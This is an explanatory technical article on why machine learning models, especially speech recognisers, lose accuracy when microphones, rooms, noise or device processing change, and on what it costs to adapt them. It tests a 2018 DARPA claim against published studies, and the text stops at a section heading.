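# Why machine learning models fail when sensors or acoustics change, and what it costs to adapt them

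## The claim that models are brittle, and the concepts needed to test it

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers give it many recordings, photographs or scans with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the right ones. How well the model then works depends on how closely the data it is used on resembles this training data. A new microphone, a different room or a replacement scanner can cause a difference between the two, which is called distribution shift.

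In July 2018, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wrote in *Reducing the Data Demands of Smart Machines* that most models are brittle and tend to break when small things change around them. It gave the example of a speech recogniser, which may need retraining on an entirely new data set if a room's acoustics or a microphone changes. DARPA added that adapting a model "can take almost as much time and energy as creating one from scratch".

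That statement makes two claims, one about damage and one about repair, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a small physical change greatly reduces a model's accuracy. The second is that restoring the accuracy takes nearly as much work as building the model did. A recogniser that collapses in a new room but recovers after ten minutes of recordings would be brittle but easy to fix. If it lost only one percentage point of accuracy but needed a year of data collection to regain it, it would be robust but hard to fix.

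DARPA also worded the repair claim in more than one way. The July statement refers to time and energy, while the formal call for proposals a month later, DARPA's *Learning with Less Labels (LwLL)* (2018), refers to labels, the right answers that people attach to examples. The call states that, for many problems, adapting a model takes nearly as many labels as training a new one. The agency's page on the programme, DARPA's *LwLL*, which now lists the work as complete, repeats this version. The two versions are not equivalent, because a team can spend little on computing and a great deal on annotators, especially for sensitive data, which DARPA said could cost up to 100 times the usual price to label. Neither the July statement nor the introduction to the call gives a measurement for the claim, so it is best read as an informed funder's judgement of the field in 2018.

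The programme was to last 36 months. Deep neural networks, the dominant kind of model, typically needed one billion to ten billion labelled examples, according to DARPA. Wade Shen, the programme manager, wanted to cut the data needed to build a model by a factor of a million, and the labelled examples needed to adapt one from millions to hundreds. The targets for the first 18 months were a thousand-fold cut and adaptation with thousands of examples. By the end, an image classifier was to score 97% from a thousand labels when built new and from a hundred when adapted. For object detection, the final target was 80% from a hundred labels in both cases. Meeting the detection target would not have disproved the repair claim, because adapting a model would still have taken as many labels as building one, although both would have taken far fewer than before. The planned tests covered images, video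 and translation, but not speech, which was DARPA's own example.

### Learning from labelled examples

A supervised model is a function *f* with a large number of adjustable values inside it, called parameters or weights. The training data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as a recording, and each y is its label, such as a transcript. A loss function *l* measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the right answer is y. Training works through the pairs in small batches and shifts the weights a little each time, so as to lower the average loss:

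empirical risk = (1/n) · Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A model's builder cares about its expected loss on all the data it could be given, which statisticians call the risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), uses the average loss on the training data to approximate the risk. This approximation is sound only if the training data and future data come from the same probability distribution.

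Developers check a model by holding back some labelled pairs and scoring it on those. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but it doesn't show how the model will perform when conditions change, because the held-back pairs usually come from the same microphones, rooms and speakers as the rest. The textbook chapter describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and had taken its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have used age, hormone levels or diet to separate the two groups almost perfectly, and it would have scored just as well on held-back samples from the same collection, but it would very likely have failed on real patients.

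Researchers call the conditions behind the training data the source domain and the new conditions the target domain. A test is matched if it uses the training conditions and mismatched otherwise. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines an expected loss for each domain. Theorists usually try to bound the target loss by the source loss plus some measure of the distance between the domains, but no such bound exists without assumptions. Suppose the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The model is now wrong wherever it used to be right, and no one could detect this from the unlabelled pictures alone.

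### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, P(X,Y), can be factored as P(Y|X)·P(X) or as P(X|Y)·P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, if someone reads the same sentence in a carpeted office and then in a tiled stairwell, the two recordings differ a lot but the correct transcript is the same. Changes of equipment and room are mostly of this kind.

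Under **label shift**, the frequencies of the labels, P(Y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, a bird-call classifier trained on species from all over the world may be used in a single forest where only a fraction of them live. Each species sounds the same, but the mix of species is different. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) recommends this assumption for recognition tasks because objects cause the sensor's readings. A new microphone violates the assumption because the same word or warbler now produces a different signal.

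Real deployments combine label shift with a change in sound. Bird classifiers often learn from Xeno-Canto, a public collection in which each recordist aims at one bird, according to *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2023). In the field, they must work on passive recordings, which capture every sound in the area, with more background noise and local species frequencies. *BIRB* (2023), a benchmark for this problem, separates the two effects with an intermediate test set of Xeno-Canto recordings in the species proportions of a site in Pennsylvania. Any drop from the ordinary test set to this one comes from label shift alone, and any further drop on the actual Pennsylvania recordings comes from the change in sound, which caused the larger drop.

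**Concept shift** is a change in which output is correct for a given input, P(Y|X). For example, one client wants a transcript with every "um" and false start, and another wants clean text. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) notes that the transcription company Rev sells both. A recogniser trained on the first style will score worse on the second, even if the audio is identical.

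The kind of shift affects what data is needed to adapt a model. The textbook chapter's standard correction for covariate shift requires recordings from the target domain but no labels for them. According to the chapter, shifts that completely change the meaning of the labels are rare, but they leave little alternative to collecting new labels and training from scratch.

Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Calling a microphone change covariate shift assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, but if the new microphone adds a hum that no training recording contains, the training data do not determine the correct label for those inputs. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measure of concept shift can then take any value. Their own measure uses optimal transport to match each target input mainly with nearby source inputs, then compares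 the labels of the matched inputs. For speech, a listener settles the question in practice by transcribing the same words despite the hum. When noise makes the words inaudible, the listener cannot transcribe them either, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole loss in performance to the model.

### Inside a speech recogniser

A recogniser works in four steps. In the first, a microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter samples the voltage, commonly 16,000 times a second, so ten seconds of the resulting waveform are 160,000 numbers. In the second, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures the energy in a set of frequency bands within each frame. The bands usually follow the mel scale, which, like human hearing, is finer at low pitches. A logarithm then compresses the range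 of loudness. The recognisers in *Massive End-to-end Models for Short Search Queries* (2023) use 128 bands, so ten seconds of speech become about a thousand columns of 128 numbers.

The encoder, a neural network, then turns those columns into a typically shorter sequence of internal values that represent each moment of sound in its context. The decoder turns that sequence into text, often in fragments of words. The room and the microphone alter the sound before it is digitized, so every later step works on the altered sound.

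The kinds of errors a recogniser makes depend partly on its decoder. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) decoder makes a separate choice at each step of the encoder's output. A transformer decoder writes one fragment of text at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far as well as on the sound. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognisers on 12 data sets, with figures as of March 2026, and finds that transformer decoders are more accurate. The leading system on short English clips gets 5.42% of words wrong on average, against 7.40% for the best CTC system, which is about five times as fast. But because a transformer decoder is also guided by its own text, it can keep writing fluently when the audio contains very little information.

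### Word error rate

Those percentages are word error rates (WER). To compute one, software lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript using the fewest possible edits. It then counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N). *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) gives the standard formula:

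WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says the ten words "please turn off the light in the kitchen before dinner", and the recogniser writes "please turn off the night in kitchen before dinner". It has substituted "night" for "light", deleted the second "the" and inserted nothing, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 20%.

Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed 100%, because each spoken word can be substituted or deleted only once. The WER can still exceed 100% because the number of insertions is unlimited. If the recogniser then writes "thank you" five times over the silence after the sentence, it adds ten words, and the WER becomes (1 + 1 + 10) / 10 = 120%.

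Error rates above 100% do occur. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven speech recognisers on recordings of company earnings calls and kept 3,611 clips from among those on which the systems disagreed most. One system had an error rate of 110.5%, and the other six ranged from 31% to 74%. Invented words raise the rate quickly in short clips. If the speaker says two words and the system adds four, the rate is at least 200%. Because the team chose the clips for difficulty, these results describe hard cases, not everyday accuracy. Insertions also matter in easy conditions. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of live dictation, extra words were the largest part of the error in nine of thirteen sets of results for English spoken in a quiet setting.

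WER has limitations that affect any test of brittleness. It counts a wrong surname the same as a wrong "the". It is also undefined on a clip with no speech, because N is zero, yet a recogniser may still produce text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's recogniser Whisper large-v3 did so for 40.3% of non-speech inputs. WER also depends on transcript style. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) compares word-for-word and tidied transcripts of the same audio, with every content word in common, and finds that they differ by 3.7% WER on recorded talks and 12.1% on meetings. The meeting figure is more than twice the leading system's average error on the leaderboard. Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capitals and filler words before counting errors, which eliminates some of this difference.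 Anyone who trains a model on tidied transcripts and then tests it in a new room against word-for-word ones will still attribute to the room some errors that come from the change in transcript style.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and "from scratch"

Few teams now train a recogniser from scratch, starting from random weights, for a single use. Most start with a model that has been pretrained on a large and broad data set and then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on data from the target domain. OpenAI pretrained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with imperfect transcripts. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), Whisper without fine-tuning often rivals systems fine-tuned for a particular benchmark. About a third of the open models on the leaderboard reuse Whisper's encoder or its design. CrisperWhisper, a fine-tuned version of Whisper,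 averages 6.67% WER there, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3. Simple fine-tuning also beat more elaborate methods in DARPA's programme, by 12.8% in average accuracy, according to *LATERAL* (Arbelle, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023), IBM's final report on its own part in the work.

This makes the repair claim harder to interpret, because it compares the cost of adapting a model with the cost of building one, and "building" has at least two meanings. If it means assembling 680,000 hours of audio, almost any adaptation costs little by comparison. If it means fine-tuning a free public model for a new product, adapting that product to a new microphone could well cost about the same, since the work is the same. DARPA's call for proposals was closer to the second meaning, because teams that built a model "from scratch" could start from existing public models and use unlimited unlabelled data,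 and DARPA counted only the labels.

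## How a microphone or a room changes the signal a model receives

A recording of speech contains the voice after the room and the microphone have altered it, plus any other sound that reaches the device. Engineers write this as

y = h * s + n

where s is the speech as it leaves the mouth, h is the response of the room and the device, n is noise and y is the recorded signal. The textbook chapter *Environmental Robustness*, which predates deep learning, starts from this equation, and it is still in use. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, a benchmark for recognising distant speech, generate their test recordings from nearly the same formula, with an extra noise term for the hiss of the device's own electronics.

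The star stands for convolution. Each speech sample produces a copy of h, starting at that sample and scaled by its value, and the overlapping copies add up. Suppose h is a 1 followed two samples later by 0.5, representing the direct sound and one echo at half the strength. Speech samples of 4, 2, 0 and 0 then become 4, 2, 2 and 1. If the speech were a single click, or impulse, the recording would be h itself, which is why engineers call the room's part of h the room impulse response.

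A microphone's response usually dies away within a few milliseconds, so it fits inside one of the recogniser's 25-millisecond frames. A room's response can last for most of a second and spread across many frames. This is much of the reason that a change of microphone is easier to handle than a change of room.

### A fixed microphone response

The Fourier transform, which splits a frame into its frequencies, turns convolution into multiplication, as long as h is much shorter than the frame. Let S(t,f) be the speech at frequency f in frame t, and H(f) the response at that frequency. Without noise, the recorded energy is

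|Y(t,f)|² = |H(f)|² · |S(t,f)|²

The recogniser then takes a logarithm, and the product becomes a sum:

ln |Y(t,f)|² = ln |S(t,f)|² + ln |H(f)|²

The last term does not depend on t, so the microphone adds the same amount to a given band in every frame.

For example, a new microphone may be 5 dB less sensitive than the old one in one frequency band. A decibel value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio, so a 5 dB loss divides the power by 10^0.5, or 3.16, and lowers its natural logarithm by 1.15. If the old microphone gave log energies of 6, 9, 7 and 10 in four frames, the new one gives 4.85, 7.85, 5.85 and 8.85. Subtracting each series' average, 8 for the old microphone and 6.85 for the new one, leaves −2, 1, −1 and 2 in both cases, which removes the shift exactly without requiring measurements of either microphone.

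This is called cepstral mean normalisation, after the cepstrum, a further transform of the log band energies that older recognisers used as input. The transform only multiplies by constants and adds, so a constant offset in the log band energies is still a constant offset in the cepstrum, and the subtraction works equally well on either. Developers apply the normalisation to every utterance, both in training and in use.

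Subtracting the average also removes some information about the speech. Droppo and Acero, in a handbook chapter also called *Environmental Robustness*, give the example of an utterance that consists only of the sound /s/. Every frame is close to the average, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing. The same happens with other hissing consonants, so they can't be told apart. They report that the method does no harm when the microphone and room stay the same, provided that there are at least four seconds of speech. Pauses also affect the result, because an utterance that is 90% silence has a very different average from one that is 10% silence. A live system can't wait for the end of the sentence, so it has to use a running average with a memory of at least five seconds.

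Correcting for a change in frequency response takes a few seconds of unlabelled audio and one subtraction per band. Droppo and Acero say this reduces errors by up to 30% on telephone recordings, where each call has its own frequency response. DARPA's description of a recogniser that needs an entirely new data set therefore looks too pessimistic for this kind of change.

The result is exact only under the conditions Levin gives in *Blind normalization of speech from different channels*: the impulse response must be shorter than the frame, the frequency response must be roughly constant across each band, and there must be no noise. If a microphone has a narrow dip inside a band, the loss varies from frame to frame, depending on how much of the speech energy falls in the dip. Droppo and Acero add that the microphone must not push large parts of the spectrum below the noise floor, since subtraction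 cannot recover speech covered by noise.

The condition about noise is less strict when only the microphone changes. Noise from traffic and fans passes through the microphone along with the voice, so a less sensitive band weakens both equally. *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions on speech* (Buccoli, Du and colleagues, 2025) models this by adding car noise to the speech and then applying the microphone's response to the mixture. The offset is then the same in every frame, even in a noisy car, apart from any hiss the device adds afterwards.

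### How much real microphones differ

Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) compared the six microphones of a single tablet in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*. The tablet came from a project in which people read newspaper sentences on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside streets. Nobody had measured the microphones in a laboratory, so they estimated the microphones' responses from eight hours of background noise. For each microphone, they computed the power in narrow frequency bands, averaged over one-minute segments, and compared the result with microphone 1.

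The differences between the tablet's microphones reached 5 dB at some frequencies. The three along the top edge were similar to one another, while the three along the bottom picked up more energy at low frequencies and less at high ones. Overall sensitivity also varied. These figures are relative and assume that every microphone received about the same sound power on average. One microphone faced backwards, and the tablet blocks some of the sound above about 1 kHz, so part of the difference may come from the microphones' positions rather than their construction. This distinction hardly matters for a recogniser, because h includes the casing as well. Despite these differences, training on some of the microphones and testing on others barely affected recognition accuracy.

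Phones have been compared under more controlled conditions. *POLIPHONE* (Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues, 2024) measured the impulse responses of 20 phone models from ten brands, each placed about three metres from a loudspeaker in an anechoic room, which absorbs nearly all echoes. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (Ewert, Putze and colleagues, 2026) convolved these responses with clinical speech recordings to simulate what each phone would have captured, then gave the simulated recordings to a classifier that separates healthy voices from disordered ones.

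On the original recordings, a classifier built on the pretrained model Wav2Vec scored 84.0%, averaged over its accuracy on the two groups. Its average score across the 20 simulated phones was 81.3%, but it scored only 71.5% on one of them, Motorola's Moto G9. Ewert and colleagues think this is probably because the phone strongly weakens sound between 0.5 and 2 kHz. Wav2Vec takes the waveform as input rather than log band energies, so a simple subtraction could not have cancelled the loss.

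Speech recognition seems less sensitive to the same kind of change. Buccoli and colleagues simulated 113 microphone responses in three cars at three levels of driving noise, and transcribed the results with the smallest version of Whisper. Some responses had a 20 dB resonance peak, which multiplies the power at that frequency by 100. Noise clearly affected the WER, but the microphone's response had no detectable effect. They tested only 20 sentences, from a standard published list, and warn that Whisper may have been trained on them. A null result from such a small test is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with what Vincent and colleagues found with real microphones.

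The task probably explains part of the contrast. Recognising a word depends mainly on how the spectrum changes from moment to moment, and a fixed offset doesn't affect those changes. A voice disorder may show up in the voice's average spectrum, which the microphone alters. Replay detection, where a system must tell a live voice from a recording played through a loudspeaker, is an even clearer case. In *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection* (2025), detectors trained on a microphone from one device and tested on a microphone from another did worse than guessing. A loudspeaker also alters the spectrum, so subtracting the average to remove the microphone's effect could remove some of the evidence of replay.

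### Why a room is harder to correct

In a room, sound reaches the microphone directly and then again as reflections from the walls, ceiling and furniture. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later. The sound keeps reflecting until the surfaces absorb its energy. The reverberation time is how long the sound takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its initial power, after the source stops.

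*Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.3 to 0.7 seconds as the typical reverberation time of a living room. Size alone does not determine reverberation time. *Treble10* (Mullins, Götz and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten furnished rooms and found 0.37 seconds in one living room and 0.87 in another of almost the same volume. Saini and colleagues used one office in three states: about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with absorbing panels. Adding furniture or panels to an office can therefore change h as much as moving to a different office.

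Take a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds. The sound falls by 60 dB in 600 milliseconds, which is 10 dB every 100 milliseconds, or only 2.5 dB over a 25-millisecond frame. Laid end to end, 24 such frames fit into the tail. Each frame therefore contains what the speaker is saying now together with the remains of what they said during the previous half second. Multiplication no longer describes this. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues replace it with a second convolution, which runs across frames:

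Y(t,f) ≈ A(0,f)·S(t,f) + A(1,f)·S(t−1,f) + A(2,f)·S(t−2,f) + … + N(t,f)

Here A(1,f) is how strongly the previous frame leaks into the current one, A(2,f) is how strongly the frame before that does, and N(t,f) is the noise.

A constant offset can't represent this leakage, because the leakage depends on what came before. Suppose a loud vowel has a power of 100 in some band, and a consonant with a power of 1 follows it 100 milliseconds later. By then the vowel's reverberation has fallen by 10 dB, to 10, so the frame holds roughly 11 units instead of 1, an increase of 10.4 dB. If the same consonant follows a silence, it gets no increase. Subtracting an average removes the same amount in both cases, so it can't correct both. The textbook chapter has a more extreme example, in which h is a single echo that arrives one frame late. The recorded spectrum in each frame then doesn't depend on what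 the speaker is saying in that frame.

Droppo and Acero report that cepstral mean normalisation starts to fail once the reverberation time approaches the length of the frame. Every room mentioned above has a reverberation time much longer than that. Even the least reverberant room simulated by Mullins and colleagues, a meeting room, has a reverberation time of 0.19 seconds, which is more than seven frames.

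In *Blind Signal Dereverberation for Machine Speech Recognition*, Sadhu and Hermansky (2022) compute spectra over windows long enough to cover the entire room impulse response, so that the room becomes an offset in the log spectrum again. They estimate that offset from speech recorded in the room and any available clean speech, subtract it, and only then calculate the recogniser's features. A recogniser can't use such long windows throughout, because half a second covers several speech sounds, whereas speech stays roughly constant over the usual frame of about 25 milliseconds. The method needs some recordings from the new room, but estimating the offset requires no transcripts.

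How much reverberation a microphone picks up relative to the voice depends on its distance from the person speaking as well as on the reverberation time. The direct sound loses 6 dB with each doubling of the distance, while the reverberation stays at about the same level throughout the room. In the recordings of Vincent and colleagues, readers held the tablet 20 to 50 centimetres from their mouths, so it picked up little reverberation relative to the voice. A smart speaker four metres away in the same room would pick up much more.

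Haeb-Umbach and colleagues note that reflections arriving within about 50 milliseconds of the direct sound help both human listeners and recognisers, because they strengthen the sound that the speaker is still making. Later reflections blur the speech. *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021) explains that this blurring smears each frequency band's changes in energy over time, which fills in the gaps between syllables.

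Engineers usually treat h as constant for the few seconds of an utterance, but it describes one particular path from mouth to microphone. It changes when the speaker turns or walks, and even when the room's temperature changes. Saini and colleagues simulate a moving speaker in some recordings by updating h about 16 times a second, and find a small additional loss of accuracy.

### Why noise is harder to correct

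Noise adds to the speech before the logarithm, so it does not turn into an offset. If P is the power of the speech in a band, after the room and microphone have acted on it, and N is the power of the noise, the recorded log energy is on average

ln(P + N) = ln P + ln(1 + N/P)

The second term is the distortion, and it contains P. The same noise therefore shifts loud speech and quiet speech by different amounts:

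| Speech level in the band, relative to the noise | Increase due to the noise |
|---|---|
| 20 dB above | 0.04 dB |
| 10 dB above | 0.4 dB |
| equal | 3.0 dB |
| 10 dB below | 10.4 dB |
| 20 dB below | 20.0 dB |

If vowels in a band are 20 dB above the noise and a faint consonant is 10 dB below it, the two are 30 dB apart in clean speech. Adding the noise reduces the gap to less than 20 dB, because it hardly changes the vowel's level but raises the consonant's to about the noise level. Subtracting the average shifts both by the same amount, so it doesn't restore the gap.

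The table gives averages, and individual frames vary around them. Speech and noise are both waves, so in any one frame they can reinforce or cancel each other. When they are equally strong at some frequency, their total can be anything from complete cancellation to 6 dB above the speech. Adding up many frequencies within a band evens out much of this variation, especially in the upper mel bands, which are wider. Droppo and Acero point out that many correction methods ignore this effect, which is safe where either speech or noise dominates but not where their levels are close.

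Cepstral mean normalisation still helps somewhat in noise, because noise raises the average and the method removes that shift. Droppo and Acero tested it on a spoken-digit recogniser trained only on clean speech. The recogniser got 99.6% of words right on clean recordings. With noise added at signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) from 0 to 20 dB, it averaged 58.3%, and normalisation raised this to 71.4%, about a third of the way back to the clean result. The system is old and its vocabulary tiny, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to current recognisers, but the limitation comes from the method's arithmetic rather than from the recogniser.

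A better correction has to vary with the SNR. Acero proposed one in *Environmental Robustness in Automatic Speech Recognition*, for a recogniser trained on a close-talking microphone and tested on a desktop one. The amount it added to the features depended on how far the speech stood above the noise at that moment, and it greatly improved accuracy on the new microphone. Changing the microphone often changes the noise too. For example, a desk microphone is further from the mouth than a headset, so replacing a headset with one changes the reverberation and the SNR as well as the fixed response.

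In the recordings of Vincent and colleagues, bus noise changed slowly and lay mostly below 400 Hz, so it masked the lowest frequency bands and left the others nearly clean. Noise in pedestrian areas changed quickly and spread over a wide range of frequencies. The team fitted a statistical model to the noise of each place and tested how well it described noise from the others. The café model described street noise well, but the street model described café noise badly. They suggest that the café recordings were more varied and so included much of what happens in a street. A measure of the difference between two places would therefore have to depend on which one supplied the training data.

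Noise can change s, the speech itself. People in loud places raise their voices, which also tends to raise the pitch and alter the balance of frequencies. Because of this change, called the Lombard effect, adding recorded noise to speech from a quiet room, a common way to make test data, does not fully reproduce how people talk in that noise.

### Processing inside the device

Devices usually process audio before a recogniser receives it. Some of this processing acts like a fixed filter, which subtracting averages can handle. One example is the 70 Hz filter that Saini and colleagues apply to imitate the weak bass of small microphones. Other steps discard information or vary from moment to moment.

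**Sampling rate.** A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Audio with 8,000 samples per second, as on traditional telephone lines, stops at 4 kHz, while a recogniser built for 16,000 takes input up to 8 kHz. Software can convert the file to the higher rate, but the upper half of the spectrum, about a quarter of the bands on the mel scale, stays empty. Those bands are useful because most of the energy in consonants lies between 2 and 8 kHz, according to Saini and colleagues, and no offset can restore them. The 4 kHz limit in the microphones simulated by Buccoli and colleagues was much milder. Their filters were gradual and would have weakened sound at 8 kHz by only about 12 dB, which may be why Whisper still worked.

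**Automatic gain.** Many devices turn the volume up when the input is quiet and down when it is loud. The gain therefore varies during a sentence, unlike a constant gain, which would be harmless because it adds the same offset to every band in every frame. If the gain rises by 12 dB in a pause, so does the background noise, and the contrast between speech and silence shrinks.

**Noise suppression.** Spectral subtraction, a classic method, estimates the average noise power in each frequency band and subtracts it from every frame. If the noise in a frame is above average, some of it remains. If it is below average, the result can be negative, and the software has to substitute a small positive value. This leaves scattered bursts of energy, which listeners hear as faint musical tones. A recogniser trained on unprocessed audio has had no examples of these bursts. Droppo and Acero warn that nonlinear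 suppression of this kind can make audio sound better to people and still cause recognition errors. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues find that standard scores for sound quality and intelligibility are only moderately related to recognition accuracy. A manufacturer that makes calls sound better may therefore make its transcripts less accurate.

**Beamforming.** A device with several microphones can combine their signals to favour sound from one direction. The simplest method delays each signal so that the talker's voice lines up in all of them, then adds them. With six microphones, the voice's power grows 36-fold, while noise that is independent at each microphone grows only sixfold, so the SNR improves by a factor of six, or 7.8 dB. Real background noise is partly shared between the microphones, which changes the gain. Because delaying and adding are linear, beamforming avoids the musical tones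 of noise suppression. On recordings from the tablet described earlier, Haeb-Umbach and colleagues report that processing with several microphones cut the WER of a strong recogniser from 11.4% to 2.7%. The benefit depends on the number of microphones and on all of them working, so a cheaper version of a product with two microphones instead of six can deliver a noticeably different signal.

A device may also reduce reverberation before it beamforms. The method that Haeb-Umbach and colleagues describe uses earlier frames to predict the late reverberation in each frame, then subtracts the prediction. It leaves the most recent frames, roughly the last 50 milliseconds, out of the prediction, which preserves the helpful early reflections.

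**Compression.** A phone call or voice message passes through a codec, software that saves bandwidth by discarding detail to store the sound in fewer bits. The textbook chapter groups codecs with microphones and telephone lines as channel distortion, which fits the equation but is only an approximation. A modern codec discards different detail depending on the sound at that moment and the available bandwidth, so its effect can vary within a single sentence.

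These steps are also hard to study from outside, because manufacturers can change them with a software update. Salvi and colleagues avoided them by recording raw audio from one microphone on each phone, without software processing or compression, so that any differences would come from the phones' recording hardware. The responses that Ewert and colleagues took from that collection leave out whatever gain control, noise suppression and compression a real app would have applied. Two apps on the same phone can process audio differently and so send a model different versions of the same sentence.

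## How much accuracy speech recognisers lose

Replacing a microphone often means moving it too. Che, Rahim and Flanagan (1992), in *Robust speech recognition in a multimedia teleconferencing environment*, tested the Sphinx recogniser, which had been trained on speech from a microphone five inches from the mouth. When they switched to a row of microphones ten feet away, word accuracy fell from 96% to 71%, so Sphinx made about seven times as many errors. The 24-fold increase in distance weakens the direct sound by about 28 dB relative to the room's reverberation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new device from that of the distance.

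In a test with three male speakers, a small neural network recovered most of the words lost with a distant microphone by converting the signal's features to resemble those from a close microphone. This brought accuracy back up to 90%. A new signal can cause errors because it is worse, or because the model has not trained on anything like it. To separate these causes, researchers can train a second model on data from the new conditions. Its error rate shows how hard the new signal is, and any further errors by the old model come from the mismatch between its training data and the new signal.

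### Changing only the microphone

In *Libri-Adapt*, Mathur, Kawsar and colleagues (2020) changed only the microphone. They played 100 hours of audiobook readings by 251 American speakers through a studio loudspeaker in a quiet room, and recorded them on six microphones at once, each 15 cm from the loudspeaker. The devices were a Shure condenser microphone, a cheap USB microphone, a Google Nexus 6 phone, the PlayStation Eye camera, and two circular microphone arrays for small computers, the Matrix Voice and the ReSpeaker. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mozilla's recogniser DeepSpeech2 on each device's recordings and tested every copy on 5.4 hours of other speech from each device.

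The table gives the WER in percent, with matched results in bold.

| Trained on | Matrix Voice | ReSpeaker | USB | Shure | Nexus 6 | PlayStation Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix Voice | **13.05** | 16.06 | 13.30 | 12.58 | 13.09 | 14.01 |
| ReSpeaker | 28.00 | **12.66** | 14.44 | 13.10 | 12.81 | 13.65 |
| USB | 20.64 | 14.49 | **11.40** | 11.61 | 11.99 | 14.24 |
| Shure | 24.95 | 16.09 | 14.41 | **10.19** | 12.73 | 16.16 |
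| Nexus 6 | 26.21 | 15.93 | 15.39 | 12.96 | **12.27** | 16.52 |
| PlayStation Eye | 24.18 | 15.21 | 15.38 | 13.07 | 15.28 | **11.39** |

The copy trained on the Shure had a word error rate (WER) of 10.19% on the Shure, 12.73% on the Nexus 6 and 24.95% on the Matrix Voice. The copy trained on the Nexus 6 had a WER of 12.27% on that phone, so about 2.1 of the 2.5 extra points come from a harder signal and the rest from the mismatch between training and test devices. The copy trained on the Matrix Voice had a WER of 13.05% on that device, so only 2.9 of the 14.8 extra points come from a harder signal and 11.9 from mismatch.

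All five copies trained on other devices did badly on the Matrix Voice. On the remaining five test devices, mismatched copies averaged 14.2% and matched copies 11.6%, a difference of 2.6 points. Differences of about one point may mean nothing, because the paper gives three different results (11.4%, 12.66% and 12.86%) for American speech on the ReSpeaker with matched training and no noise.

The loss of accuracy was also one-sided. The copy trained on the Matrix Voice had a WER of 12.58% on the Shure, slightly better than on its own device. A likely reason is that all six copies started from the same pretrained recogniser, which already handled ordinary recordings well, with a WER of 8.22% on the original audiobook speech. Fine-tuning on the Matrix Voice exposed the copy to an unusual signal, and it apparently kept most of its earlier ability. The Shure copy had probably never been trained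 on a signal like the Matrix Voice's.

It's unclear what makes that signal unusual. The Matrix Voice is advertised as performing beamforming, dereverberation and noise cancellation on the device, and the last two can alter speech differently from moment to moment. But the ReSpeaker also processes its audio, and the copy trained on that audio did worst of all on the Matrix Voice. Mathur and colleagues did not compare the Matrix Voice with and without its processing, so the cause could be the software, the hardware or a fault in that particular unit.

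Replaying recordings through a loudspeaker made it practical to give every microphone identical speech, but the loudspeaker adds its own frequency response. Mathur and colleagues argue that this affects all six microphones equally, so the comparison is still fair. That is reasonable for the ordinary microphones but less certain for an array with software for distant speech, because 15 cm is an unusually short distance for such a device.

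Vincent and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion using CHiME-3 recordings from the six-microphone tablet described earlier. They trained one model on each microphone and tested all six on every microphone, using real speech from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets. On each of the five forward-facing microphones, the error rates of the best and worst models differed by at most 4.2 points. On one of them, the model trained on that same microphone did worst, with an error rate of 18.91% against 16.80% for the best model.

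The choice of test microphone mattered far more. WERs ranged from 16.8% to 29.5% on the forward-facing microphones and from 64.5% to 75.5% on the rear one, which had the lowest SNR. Even the model trained on the rear microphone got nearly two words in three wrong there, so most of the loss came from a poor signal. That model was the best of the six on four of the other five microphones, which resembles the one-sided result for the Matrix Voice. The advantage disappeared when the team trained only on real recordings, without simulated ones.

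The two studies are compatible. The tablet's microphones were all of the same brand and type, and the models received their signals without enhancement. Those models had also trained on speech from four noisy places, so they could already handle more variation than a change of microphone added. The copies in Libri-Adapt had been fine-tuned on a single device in a quiet room, yet they lost only 2.6 points on average from mismatch, excluding the Matrix Voice. Replacing a microphone therefore usually has little effect on a recogniser's accuracy. A device with unusual output can be an exception, and a buyer can't reliably identify one from its specifications, since the ReSpeaker's are similar to the Matrix Voice's.

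### Moving across the room

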